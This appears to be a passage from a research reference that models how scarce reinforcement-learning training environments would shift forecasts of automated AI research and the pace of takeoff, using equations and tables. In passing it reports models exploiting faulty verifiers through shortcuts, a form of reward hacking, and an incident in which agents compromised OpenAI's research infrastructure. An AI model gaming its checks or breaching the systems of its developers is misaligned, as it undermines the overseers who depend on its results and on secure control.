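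Now suppose a faster pipeline doubles the number of candidates, but the share with faulty verifiers rises from 10% to 20%. The developer keeps 800 sound tasks and 2,400 faulty ones. By the same calculation, the larger set has negative value. All these rates are invented, and a developer who checks for shortcuts, as Reflection did, can remove many of the bad tasks. But the example illustrates why a forecast needs the number of sound tasks, or at least an error rate alongside the total.

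Verifiers that reject correct work are less dangerous than those that accept incorrect work, because they don't teach the model to cheat. If a verifier rejects every solution, the model never succeeds and the filter discards the task. A verifier that rejects only some correct solutions wastes part of the training and may teach the model arbitrary preferences. In both cases, the count overstates the useful supply.

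A better model writes and checks tests more carefully, but it also finds more shortcuts when it trains on them. Automation therefore increases the supply of useful environments only if checking improves at least as fast as the ability to exploit mistakes. If the only reported result for a pipeline is how many environments run properly, readers cannot tell whether checking is keeping up.

### How much progress has depended on reinforcement learning

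No published measurement separates the effect of new environments from the effect of the computation and algorithms that use them. The change in the pace of progress when companies scaled up reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, with other models by fitting a separate trend to each group. It finds that reasoning models have a one-time jump in performance and then improve two to three times as fast as other models.

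If reinforcement learning caused all of each speedup and the older sources of progress continued at their old pace, reinforcement learning's share of current progress would be the extra growth divided by the total. A 40% speedup gives 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%, and a 90% speedup gives 47%. A trend two to three times as fast gives between 50% and 67%. These estimates would be too low if pretraining was slowing at the same time, because reinforcement learning would also have had to make up for that slowdown. Environments account for an unknown part of reinforcement learning's share.

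A developer could produce a one-time jump with one large stock of tasks, but a permanently faster trend suggests that the developer has to keep adding new tasks or more computation for training on them.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, but nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's figures are evidence that environments are valuable, and much weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. Davidson accepts that both contributed, since reinforcement learning made progress easier for a given amount of research effort.

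Anthropic's researchers also began using much better coding agents in late 2025, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. OpenAI reports that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

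In August, further security restrictions applied only to Astra, the company's new flagship model. In the following week, reinforcement learning workloads used 59.2% less computation for Astra-class models. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computation almost at once, so a shortage of places to train one model didn't leave the processors idle. But these figures measure only how busy the processors were, not whether training the other models was as valuable. The restriction also concerned secure places to run environments rather than a lack of tasks.

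### Does faster pretraining reduce the need for environments?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes figures OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. On the paper's logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. So something other than training environments has been very quickly improving OpenAI's base models, the models that pretraining produces.

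The cause of the acceleration affects how long it will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated and used spare computation for larger runs. If so, much of the acceleration is a one-time recovery. AI may also have helped. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credit their coding agent Codex with helping to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI can speed up pretraining research much more than environment building, the AI Futures Model's fixed ratio between algorithms and data would be wrong.

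A lower loss still doesn't make environments unnecessary. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Broad capability measures have also stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR's researchers, that models differ in how well they use additional output. Developers teach models to use longer reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, so if this explanation is right, environments would still have an important role.

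Pretraining and reinforcement learning can partly replace each other. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A company short of environments could instead put more of its computation into pretraining. GATE uses a single measure of computation, so it unrealistically allows this substitution without any loss, while a model that required a fixed number of environments per unit of computation would not allow it at all.

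Better pretraining also changes which environments are useful. If a model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of 64 attempts is only 6%. If a better base model raises the success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 73%, and a task that was too hard to train on becomes usable without anyone rebuilding it. The same improvement makes other tasks too easy. A developer with a large stock of unsolved tasks would then need fewer new ones for a while, while a developer whose stock is mostly bug fixes would need harder tasks sooner.

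## How far the dates move when environments are a separate input

No published run of GATE, AI 2027's supplements or the AI Futures Model varies the supply of training environments and reports the effect on the date. Such a test would change only how fast environments accumulate and compare the resulting dates. Users can't run it themselves because neither Epoch AI's playground for GATE nor the AI Futures Project's website has a setting for environments.

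Lifland's adjustment isn't such a run, because he made it by judgment after the simulation, and it covers both data shortages and undiscovered model errors. Readers can't tell from it how he would have adjusted for a larger or smaller supply. The critics who simulated a shortage of project records estimated a delay, but not with any of these models.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to modelling this effect. They describe AI progress as a network of inputs where each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. In one version, algorithms, training compute and data together produce AI capabilities. In another, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more data. But when they put numbers into the model, they switch to a form where capabilities depend only on algorithms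 and training compute. They use it to test whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, and don't forecast a date. They say there are "minimal existing estimates" of what AI companies spend on data, and leave a separate research sector for data to future work.

### Adding environments to the research equation

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler model use the same equation for software progress,

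dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly further gains become harder. The extension below is this reference's own illustration, with round numbers that no forecaster has proposed. It replaces R with

R^(1−α) · V^α

where V is the supply of useful environments, meaning sound ones that current models can still learn from. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, then 10% more environments raise the combined effort by about 3%.

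Dividing the new equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g_S = S^(−β) · R^(1−α) · V^α

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_S = (1−α) · ln R + α · ln V − β · ln S

The rate of change of a quantity's logarithm is its growth rate, so differentiating with respect to time gives

(dg_S/dt) / g_S = (1−α) · g_R + α · g_V − β · g_S

where g_R and g_V are the growth rates of research effort and environments. On a steady path, software efficiency grows at a constant rate and the left side is zero. Rearranging gives

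g_S = [(1−α) · g_R + α · g_V] / β

Cunningham and colleagues use the same steady-path step to infer the returns to research from past growth rates. Adding the growth rate of training compute gives the growth rate of effective compute. The time to a milestone is the natural-log distance to it in effective compute, divided by that rate.

The illustration sets β to 0.4, research growth to 0.5 a year and training-compute growth to 1.0 a year. These are continuous rates, so research grows about 1.65-fold each year and training compute about 2.7-fold. The compute figure is close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth until 2029 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where Kwa presented his model. The milestone is an arbitrary point 10 natural-log units away, or about 22,000 times today's effective compute.

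If environments keep pace with research, α drops out of the equation. Software efficiency grows at 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, or about 3.5-fold a year, which matches one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for the whole training process. The milestone is then 10 / 2.25 = 4.4 years away. If people build the environments and the supply grows at only 0.2, or 22% a year, software efficiency grows at

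(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 1.03

and the wait is 10 / 2.03, or 4.9 years.

| Treatment of environments | Weight α | Growth of supply, g_V | Growth of software efficiency, g_S | Years to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply grows with research | Any | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.4 |
| People build them | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 4.9 |
| AI builds them | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 4.0 |
| Strict limit on research | None | 0.2 | 0.50 | 6.7 |

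The AI Futures Model assumes that the supply of data grows with research. Making the same assumption about environments gives the same date as leaving them out, so a forecaster can't tell from the date alone whether the omission matters.

### Can other research make up for missing environments?

Under the strict limit, research effort can't grow faster than the supply of environments, however many researchers and processors a company adds. The delay is 2.2 years under the strict limit and half a year in the human-built case, although supply grows at 0.2 in both. Even if supply stopped growing, the version with a weight of 0.3 would reach the milestone in 5.3 years, well before the strict-limit version would with a growing supply. How easily developers can substitute other inputs therefore matters more than how fast the supply of environments grows.

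The weighted version lets researchers compensate for a shortage of environments. They might find a way for the model to learn more from each attempt at the weekday bug, or improve pretraining so that tasks that were too hard for the model become usable. The strict version rules out both this and any gain from a surplus of environments, so if AI increased the supply at 0.8 a year, research would become the limit and the milestone would be 4.4 years away instead of 4.0.

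A more general formula covers the cases in between:

[(1−α) · R^ρ + α · V^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The AI Futures Model combines coding labor and experiment compute in this way. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the weighted version, and as ρ becomes more negative it approaches the strict limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the formula to AI labor and compute with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2. With compute fixed, more labor raises output towards a ceiling that works out to 32 times the starting level. If environments had a weight of 0.3 and their supply were fixed, the ceiling on combined effort would be about 410 times the starting level at a ρ of −0.2, but only 1.8 times at a ρ of −2.

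Nobody has estimated ρ for environments, so choosing between 4.9 and 6.7 years is a matter of judgment. Economists have tried to measure how well labor and compute replace each other in AI research, where they at least have some company data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and found the two to be strong substitutes in its baseline model. The paper acknowledges that compute may still be a binding limit if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

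### What the steady path leaves out

A shortage that begins today doesn't immediately reduce the growth of software efficiency to its new steady rate. Research effort is already high enough to sustain growth of 1.25, and the growth rate falls only as further gains become harder and effort fails to keep up. Solving the equation from today's growth rate, with S starting at 1, gives

S^β = 1 + (β · 1.25 / k) · (e^(kt) − 1)

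where k is the growth rate of combined effort and t is the time in years. The wait is then 4.7 years if people build the environments, 4.2 if AI does and 5.5 under the strict limit. The steady path therefore roughly doubles the delay that the strict limit causes. With a ρ of −2, the value the AI Futures Model uses between coding tasks, the wait is 5.0 years, closer to the weighted version than to the strict limit. Five years is too short for research to get very far ahead of environments: at these rates R grows about 4.5 times as much as V. Over a much longer period, any negative ρ would eventually pull growth down to the strict limit's rate.

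A nearer milestone leaves even less time for a shortage to have an effect. If the milestone were one year away at today's pace, a strict limit that took hold now would delay it by less than a month. This is relevant to the November 2026 forecasts, which place a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But research also speeds up sharply in those forecasts, so human builders would fall behind faster than in this calculation.

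The date also depends on when the shortage starts and how long it lasts. If developers have twice as many useful environments as they need today, the shortage under the strict limit begins after 2.3 years and delays the milestone by about four months. Suppose instead that environments have a weight of 0.3, and that their supply grows at a rate of 0.2 for two years while people build them, after which AI raises the growth rate to 0.8. The milestone then arrives in 4.5 years, less than a month later than with no shortage, because the later surplus makes up for most of the earlier shortfall.

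Models outgrow some tasks, which complicates the supply figure. If a constant share of environments becomes too easy each year, the useful stock is smaller, but in the long run it still grows at the same rate as the output of new environments. If faster progress makes tasks obsolete sooner, g_V falls unless builders speed up.

The calculation also holds the growth rate of research effort constant, although slower software progress would mean less capable AI researchers. If research effort instead grows at 0.275 plus a tenth of the growth rate of effective compute, which gives 0.5 when environments keep pace, the human-built case takes 5.1 years on the steady path instead of 4.9. A full model would also let better AI raise g_V, whereas the table assumes 0.8.

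### How much weight environments deserve

Cunningham and colleagues estimate α by showing that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. Combining Anthropic's reported $1 billion for environments with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computation gives environments a 5% share. At that weight, human-built environments would delay the milestone by only about a month on the steady path.

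This share is probably too low. It combines figures from two companies and counts only purchased environments. If a fifth of research computation also goes to generating data, as some people guess, the share rises to about 24%, although much of that data is ordinary text. Spending also understates an input's value when a company can't buy as much as it wants, so while good builders are scarce, another well-built environment may be worth much more than its price. But including researchers' salaries would lower the share.

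*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that better text supplied about two-thirds of the improvement in pretraining, which suggests a much higher weight. If environments mattered as much as this for the rest of AI progress, the human-built case would take 5.7 years and the AI-built case 3.6. A weight of 0.3 lies between the spending share and two-thirds, but neither measures environments well enough to confirm it.

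### Compared with other uncertainties

Kokotajlo's time-horizon forecast was far more sensitive to the shape of the trend. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that assuming exponential growth, rather than doublings that get progressively easier, delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years. That is ten times the delay from human-built environments in the steady-path calculation and more than twice the delay from the strict limit.

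That choice has mattered less since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shifted most weight to coding uplift, which the forecasters expect to grow almost exponentially until the Automated Coder is close. But current uplift is hard to measure. In the simplest version of the method, the wait is 21 months with Kokotajlo's estimate of 2, 44 months with 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, and 13 months with the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported.

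| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Exponential time-horizon growth, Kokotajlo's settings | 5 years later |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 in the simplest uplift method | About 2 years later |
| β of 0.9 in METR's simpler model | 1–2 years later |
| Adding experiment compute to AI 2027's method, Lifland's settings | About 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo's revisions from December 2025 to April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier |
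| Strict limit on environments | 1.1–2.2 years later |
| Human-built environments | 0.3–0.5 years later |
| AI-built environments | 0.3–0.4 years earlier |

The last three lines come from the illustration, with and without the steady-path assumption. The milestones differ, so only the rough sizes of the shifts are comparable. A strict limit would matter as much as the structural changes forecasters have made to their models. The other two treatments of environments move the date by less than the shift in Kokotajlo's median that the AI Futures Project reported in April, which came from a single quarter's new evidence.

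Uncertainty about β also moves the illustrative date more than human-built environments do. In this equation, the returns to research effort (r) equal 1/β, so a β of 0.4 implies an r of 2.5. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values put the milestone 5.1 to 6.3 years away even when environments keep pace. But they hardly change the delay from a shortage of environments, which is still about half a year in the human-built case and about two years under the strict limit.

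The gap between research growth and environment growth affects the delay more. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, a rate of 1.1, and that r is 1. If human-built environments grew at only 0.2, the delay would be 0.7 years with a weight of 0.3 and 3.6 years under the strict limit. Whether anything can replace environments therefore matters more when the rest of research grows faster.

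### Which cases are plausible

For coding, the evidence favors a supply of environments that grows at least as fast as research. AI already does most of the routine work of turning repositories into tasks. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and see which ones help, whereas fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers may find it easier to expand the supply of post-training data than to keep improving pretraining text by filtering it, and that AI could help design the environments.

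A growth rate of 0.2 also looks low for human builders, at least as a figure for hiring. By published estimates, headcount at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year, a continuous rate of 0.7 to 1.1. Even if environment companies hired that quickly, their useful output could grow at just 0.2 if most of the extra work was poor or had no teaching value. Some loss of quality is likely because experts are scarce and work is hard to check, but no one has measured how much.

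Some observers doubt that paying experts to write individual examples drives much of AI progress. One such estimate is that holding each company's spending on this work at about $100 million a year would slow progress by less than 25%. In the illustration, human-built environments slow the growth of effective compute by 10% and the strict limit slows it by 33%, so the estimate fits the first case better. The comparison is indirect, because AI could continue to expand the supply while spending on experts stayed fixed. These observers expect that to happen, arguing that data generation is unusually easy for AI to speed up and that most human labeling requires decent judgment more than expertise beyond the model's own.

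The Automated Coder therefore most likely arrives within about half a year, earlier or later, of the date it would arrive without a shortage. A period in which humans build the environments, followed by a surplus built by AI, would produce a shift in this range. Time horizons have also kept growing fast, which is evidence against a strict limit so far.

The strict limit is more plausible for particular skills than for AI research as a whole. Forethought distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage, where a coverage shortage means that the existing data has no examples of some skills. It thinks such shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks and how hard specialized data is to gather. If skills carry over poorly, V consists of many separate supplies, and a surplus of one can't make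 up for a shortage of another. A developer with a million bug-fixing tasks and none that reward a good choice of experiments could be near the strict limit for research taste, even if its total stock of environments more than doubled every year.

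## Whether scarce environments would stop takeoff from accelerating

A shortage of environments that delays the Automated Coder by only a few months could still have a large effect afterwards. In a software intelligence explosion, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If scarce environments make every doubling take 50% longer, later milestones are delayed but progress still accelerates. The acceleration can end if scarcity slows later doublings more than earlier ones.

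Forethought's argument of September 2026, that data shortages would only slow an explosion, covers training data of every kind, including environments.

### Forethought's argument

It starts at "AI-human parity", the point where an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI and people together might then supply ten times as much cognitive labor as people alone. If labor accounts for half of research progress, software would improve about three times as fast as before.

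From that point on, data could fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Another thousand bugs as easy as the weekday bug would add quantity. Harder tasks that exercise the same skills, such as rewriting the whole date library, would raise quality. Tasks that reward choosing good experiments would extend coverage to a skill that fixing the library's bugs doesn't train.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate gains in software efficiency, which include reaching the same ability with less data. More experiments require more computation, but researchers can reuse the same data. This reasoning applies better to text than to environments. A company can compare two training methods on the same thousand bugs, but as models improve, those bugs become too easy and the models need harder environments. Forethought classifies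 that need as one of quality, so the problem returns as a shortage of quality.

The argument about quality rests on a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. Most improvements so far have moved data towards this ceiling. Developers filter out poor text and pay experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Environment companies have AI models rebuild software that people wrote.

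Above the ceiling, AI has nothing left to copy, so it has to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen, through amplification as in AI 2027, or design environments that teach it to write better software than anyone has written. Forethought expects this to be slower and to use more computation, but it doesn't expect progress to stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments around tasks they can verify but couldn't do themselves. The slowdown may also be small, since data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for years, possibly without progress slowing.

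The coverage problem comes from AI's own discoveries. Current models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned about the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material exists, and a few AI-written papers would be a poor substitute. Environments that people built around the old research methods also become less useful. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but do worse than them on techniques it invented. Companies can make up for this by generating many examples or finding methods that learn from fewer, but both take time. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

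The conclusion also depends on these handicaps being about the same size at every stage. The premise is that losing human material makes the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI harder by about the same proportion as the step from there to superintelligence. In Forethought's example, the first step would take four months and the second one month without a data limit. With a limit, they take six months and one and a half. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. The author would be surprised if data limits made an explosion take more than twice as long, but the essay offers no calculation to support this.

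In a footnote, the author considers that data may become gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. Past trends would then already include some of the slowdown, and progress beyond the ceiling would accelerate more than forecast. The author thinks a single drop at the ceiling is more likely. Neither scenario covers the case that would slow progress the most, in which good data keeps getting harder to make as AI moves further beyond human ability.

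### The delay before parity

Forethought concedes that, before parity, data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There are abundant records of code but few of good research taste. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly to other tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of a large and varied research process.

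An explosion could therefore start late and still accelerate. Someone who accepts the whole argument can believe without contradiction that environments will be the main obstacle until parity and a minor one afterwards.

Human builders are still useful for some time after parity. Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists, and to keep helping to build environments until fairly far into the intelligence explosion. So early in takeoff, part of the supply of environments may still depend on people who can't work much faster than before.

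### Practice material that doesn't exist

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI companies lack the material from which AI could learn most valuable work. He says models become good at what they practice, but their training text mostly describes work without recording how people did it. Claude, for example, can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed thinks that learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help where there are no relevant examples.

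Reed makes an exception for coding, because a program's text is the work itself. His essay is mainly about what happens after AI has automated its own research. He doubts that a datacenter full of automated researchers could master drone design or corporate management without long experience in the world. In the AI Futures Model's terms, he is objecting to a short gap between the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI.

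He later extended it to AI research. According to Transformer, he thinks research consists of many skills that each take real experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. He suspects that even a very good automated researcher would be weak at inventing new paradigms. Small frictions would add up and make takeoff last several years longer.

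For AI research, the reply is that the work already happens inside the company, which can watch where its models fail and build tests and environments for those failures. Reed himself notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. The reply is strongest where feedback comes quickly. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, so an AI gets few chances to practice deciding how to set one up, and small experiments are only a partial substitute.

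For other kinds of work, Forethought relies on the difference between a trained model and a learning algorithm. AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to play chess or Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go. If AI researchers find an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, companies can collect the missing data afterwards. A thousand people recording the same job for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

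Reed doubts that researchers could recognize such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that they could develop it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as specialized accounting software or old government computer systems. That seems a reasonable way to find methods that transfer widely, but it can't supply information that doesn't exist yet. Reed points out that customers reveal what they want only by choosing among real products, so no simulation can contain their choices in advance. This would limit an AI running a business much more than one training a better model.

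### Verifiers for work that AI doesn't understand

Reed's other objection, which applies directly to environments, is that an AI can't tell whether it has improved at a skill if it doesn't understand what success looks like. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. AI that improves itself against such measures might only appear to approach superintelligence. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

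Forethought again replies that checking is easier than solving. In mathematics, AI can write many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. The SWE-bench finding suggests that this advantage is smaller for software, where a change can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. It may be smaller still for research taste, since the value of a research direction can take months to become clear.

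AI research has one test that is hard to game for long, which is whether each new model speeds up the work. But this test is slow and imprecise, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic shows.

Forethought's argument can hold even if verifiers are faulty. If half of the solutions they accept are bad at every level of AI ability, each step takes longer by the same proportion, so progress can still accelerate. Progress might not accelerate if the proportion of bad solutions rises as AI's work becomes harder to understand. Reed gives good reasons to expect such a rise outside coding, but doesn't estimate how fast it would happen.

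A different objection, from a reader's comment on Forethought's essay, is that researchers need fresh judgment as their field moves, and acquiring it quickly means learning from few examples. An explosion might therefore be difficult or impossible before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought partly answers this in its account of parity, where it says AI can make up for less efficient learning with speed, numbers, and constant checking and testing. But those strengths help less if AI's judgment goes out of date faster than it can gather new experience.

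### The ratio of successive doublings

The AI Futures Model provides a way to test the premise that a data limit affects every stage equally. When training compute and experiments stay fixed, its growth rate for software efficiency is proportional to

S^(−β) · T,

where T is research taste and β the difficulty of further gains. Taste itself improves with effective compute, by m doublings for each doubling. With training compute fixed, effective compute doubles whenever S does, so T is proportional to S^m and the growth rate is proportional to

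S^(m−β).

Growth accelerates if m is larger than β. One doubling of taste takes 1/m doublings of S, and over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m). The next doubling of taste therefore takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last one. A b below 1 means acceleration. The AI Futures Project calls this case a "taste-only singularity", because it needs no help from better coding or more computing power.

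A constant proportional loss of research output doesn't change b. If data problems cut output by a third at every level of S, each doubling takes 50% longer, but β and m stay the same. With a β of 0.315 and an m of 0.45, b is 0.81 with or without the loss. Forethought's conclusion therefore follows directly from its premise.

If the tax begins between two doublings, the later one takes 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.22 times as long as the earlier one. This slowdown could still look alarming, but the next doubling would again take 0.81 times as long as the one before it.

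A growing tax, by contrast, adds to β. At these values, acceleration ends if each doubling of software efficiency cuts research output by a further 9%. Forethought argues that losing human material hurts the later steps no more than the earlier ones. This is plausible for a resource that disappears once, but less obviously true of verifiers, which may get harder to write as the work they check gets more advanced.

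### A fixed supply of human-built environments

The extension that follows is this reference's own and doesn't appear in any of the forecasts. It uses the same weighted formula as the calculation of dates, with a weight of α on environments. If people build all the environments and their output hardly changes during takeoff, a doubling of taste raises the combined effort by only 1 − α doublings. In the formula for b, which now describes doublings of combined effort, m becomes

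m(1 − α).

With a weight of 0.4, m falls from 0.45 to 0.27 and b rises from 0.81 to 1.12. Each doubling then takes 12% longer than the last, so takeoff stops accelerating. A fixed input, unlike a tax, falls further behind the rest of research with every step.

If AI builds environments too, their supply may rise by n doublings for each doubling of effective compute. The full expression is

m(1 − α) + αn.

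When n equals m, environments keep pace with research and b returns to 0.81, which is in effect the assumption about data in the AI Futures Model. For takeoff to keep accelerating at all, n only has to exceed about 0.11, which means about 8% more useful environments for each doubling of effective compute.

The next table converts these values into months, assuming that software efficiency is growing tenfold every three months when takeoff begins. This pace serves only to make the cases easy to compare.

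| Case | b | Months for the first thousandfold gain | Months for the next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments keep pace with research | 0.81 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Constant tax of 50% on every step | 0.81 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Fixed human-built supply, α = 0.4 | 1.12 | 10.6 | 14.4 |
| Slowly growing AI-built supply, α = 0.4, n = 0.2 | 0.93 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Fast-growing AI-built supply, α = 0.4, n = 0.8 | 0.72 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

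During the first thousandfold gain, the tax and the fixed supply cause fairly similar delays. The next thousandfold gain takes about four times as long with the fixed supply. Over both gains, takeoff with the fixed supply takes three times as long as when environments keep pace, which is more than the factor of two that Forethought expects. With the slowly growing AI-built supply, takeoff takes about 1.7 times as long, which is within that factor.

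Two gains of a thousandfold each make a millionfold gain, or six factors of ten. That is the low end of the estimate in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which puts the room for improvement after AI automates research at 6 to 16 factors of ten. No version of the model can accelerate forever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that frictions usually bend this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. It also suggests that training on experience that AI generates for itself may overcome a data shortage quite smoothly.

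Progress would still be fast if it stopped accelerating. Even with a fixed supply, software efficiency in the table improves a millionfold in just over two years. If human builders tripled their useful output every year, growth would stay close to its starting pace of tenfold every three months. A b slightly above 1 would therefore offer only limited comfort to people who worry that takeoff would leave little time to react.

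### How much weight it would take

With a completely fixed supply, acceleration ends when α exceeds

1 − β/m,

which is 30% for the values used so far. Both spending shares from the calculation of dates, 5% and 24%, fall below that threshold, while the two-thirds share from pretraining is far above it. A fixed supply might or might not end acceleration, then, even in this fairly explosive case.

The threshold depends heavily on how explosive takeoff would otherwise be. Here m/β corresponds to r, the returns to research effort. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at least at first. At an r of 1.2, a fixed input with a weight of 17% is enough to stop progress from accelerating. At 1.9, the top of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, the weight would have to exceed 47%.

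These calculations assume that extra research can partly replace missing environments. If research and environments are more strongly complementary, a fixed supply of environments sets a ceiling, as in the calculation of dates, and acceleration must end whatever the value of m. At a ρ of −2, the ceiling is so low that an explosion would hardly start.

The estimates of r and β may also overstate the returns to research, because they come from years in which companies were buying more and better human data. This will happen if a forecaster credits all the resulting progress to researchers and computation, and the supply of data was growing faster than those inputs. Forethought accepts that Millidge's point about data may be right, and that forecasts of an explosion have been too aggressive if improvements in data quality are about to become much harder. It replies that the extra difficulty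 arrives only once. That addresses the worry about the human-quality ceiling, but it doesn't correct an estimate of r that was too high from the start.

Computation may be a more serious obstacle than data. Some software advances work better in larger training runs, and training runs can't grow much while hardware stays fixed. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast without that growth, which would halve r. An r of 1.2 would then fall to 0.6, well below the level needed for acceleration, even if environments were plentiful.

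### When the supply comes from AI

Reed's second objection makes n important because only sound environments count. Suppose each doubling of effective compute lets AI produce twice as many environments, while the share with reliable verifiers falls by 40%. The number of sound environments still rises by 20%, which gives an n of 0.26 and a b of 0.90. If the reliable share instead halves each time, the number of sound environments doesn't grow, so n is zero and b returns to 1.12.

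Acceleration can therefore continue while quality steadily declines, as long as output grows faster than quality falls. For coding, existing pipelines make a positive n very likely. For research taste, the evidence on automated building doesn't settle whether the number of sound environments grows with AI's ability, or only the total number.

An m of 0.45 is also well above the AI Futures Project's own median. Its December 2025 settings for Lifland gave 0.248, which makes b 1.21 before accounting for scarce environments. At that value takeoff already doesn't accelerate, but scarce environments would still slow it. A fixed supply of environments with a weight of 0.4 raises b to 2.17, so each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last.

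At the same median, AI-built environments could bring b below 1. This happens if n is above about 0.42, meaning that the number of useful environments grows by more than about 33% with each doubling of effective compute. A model with environments as a separate input could therefore predict an explosion where the published median does not, or no explosion where it does.

More explosive takeoffs tend to go with early dates. In 17% of the project's simulations, b was below 0.7, about the value that AI 2027's takeoff forecast implied. Among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had b below 0.7. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so the median from December 2025 probably understates how explosive they think takeoff will be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had already adjusted some forecasters' settings for research taste.

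### A published model with human-only tasks

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a related condition by a different route. The model divides AI research into many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress shrinks the human-only share, which Tadepalli calls a gain in capability, and raises the research output of each unit of computation on tasks that AI can already do, which is a gain in efficiency. With human staff and hardware fixed, an explosion requires both:

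r_C > 1 and r_E > 1.

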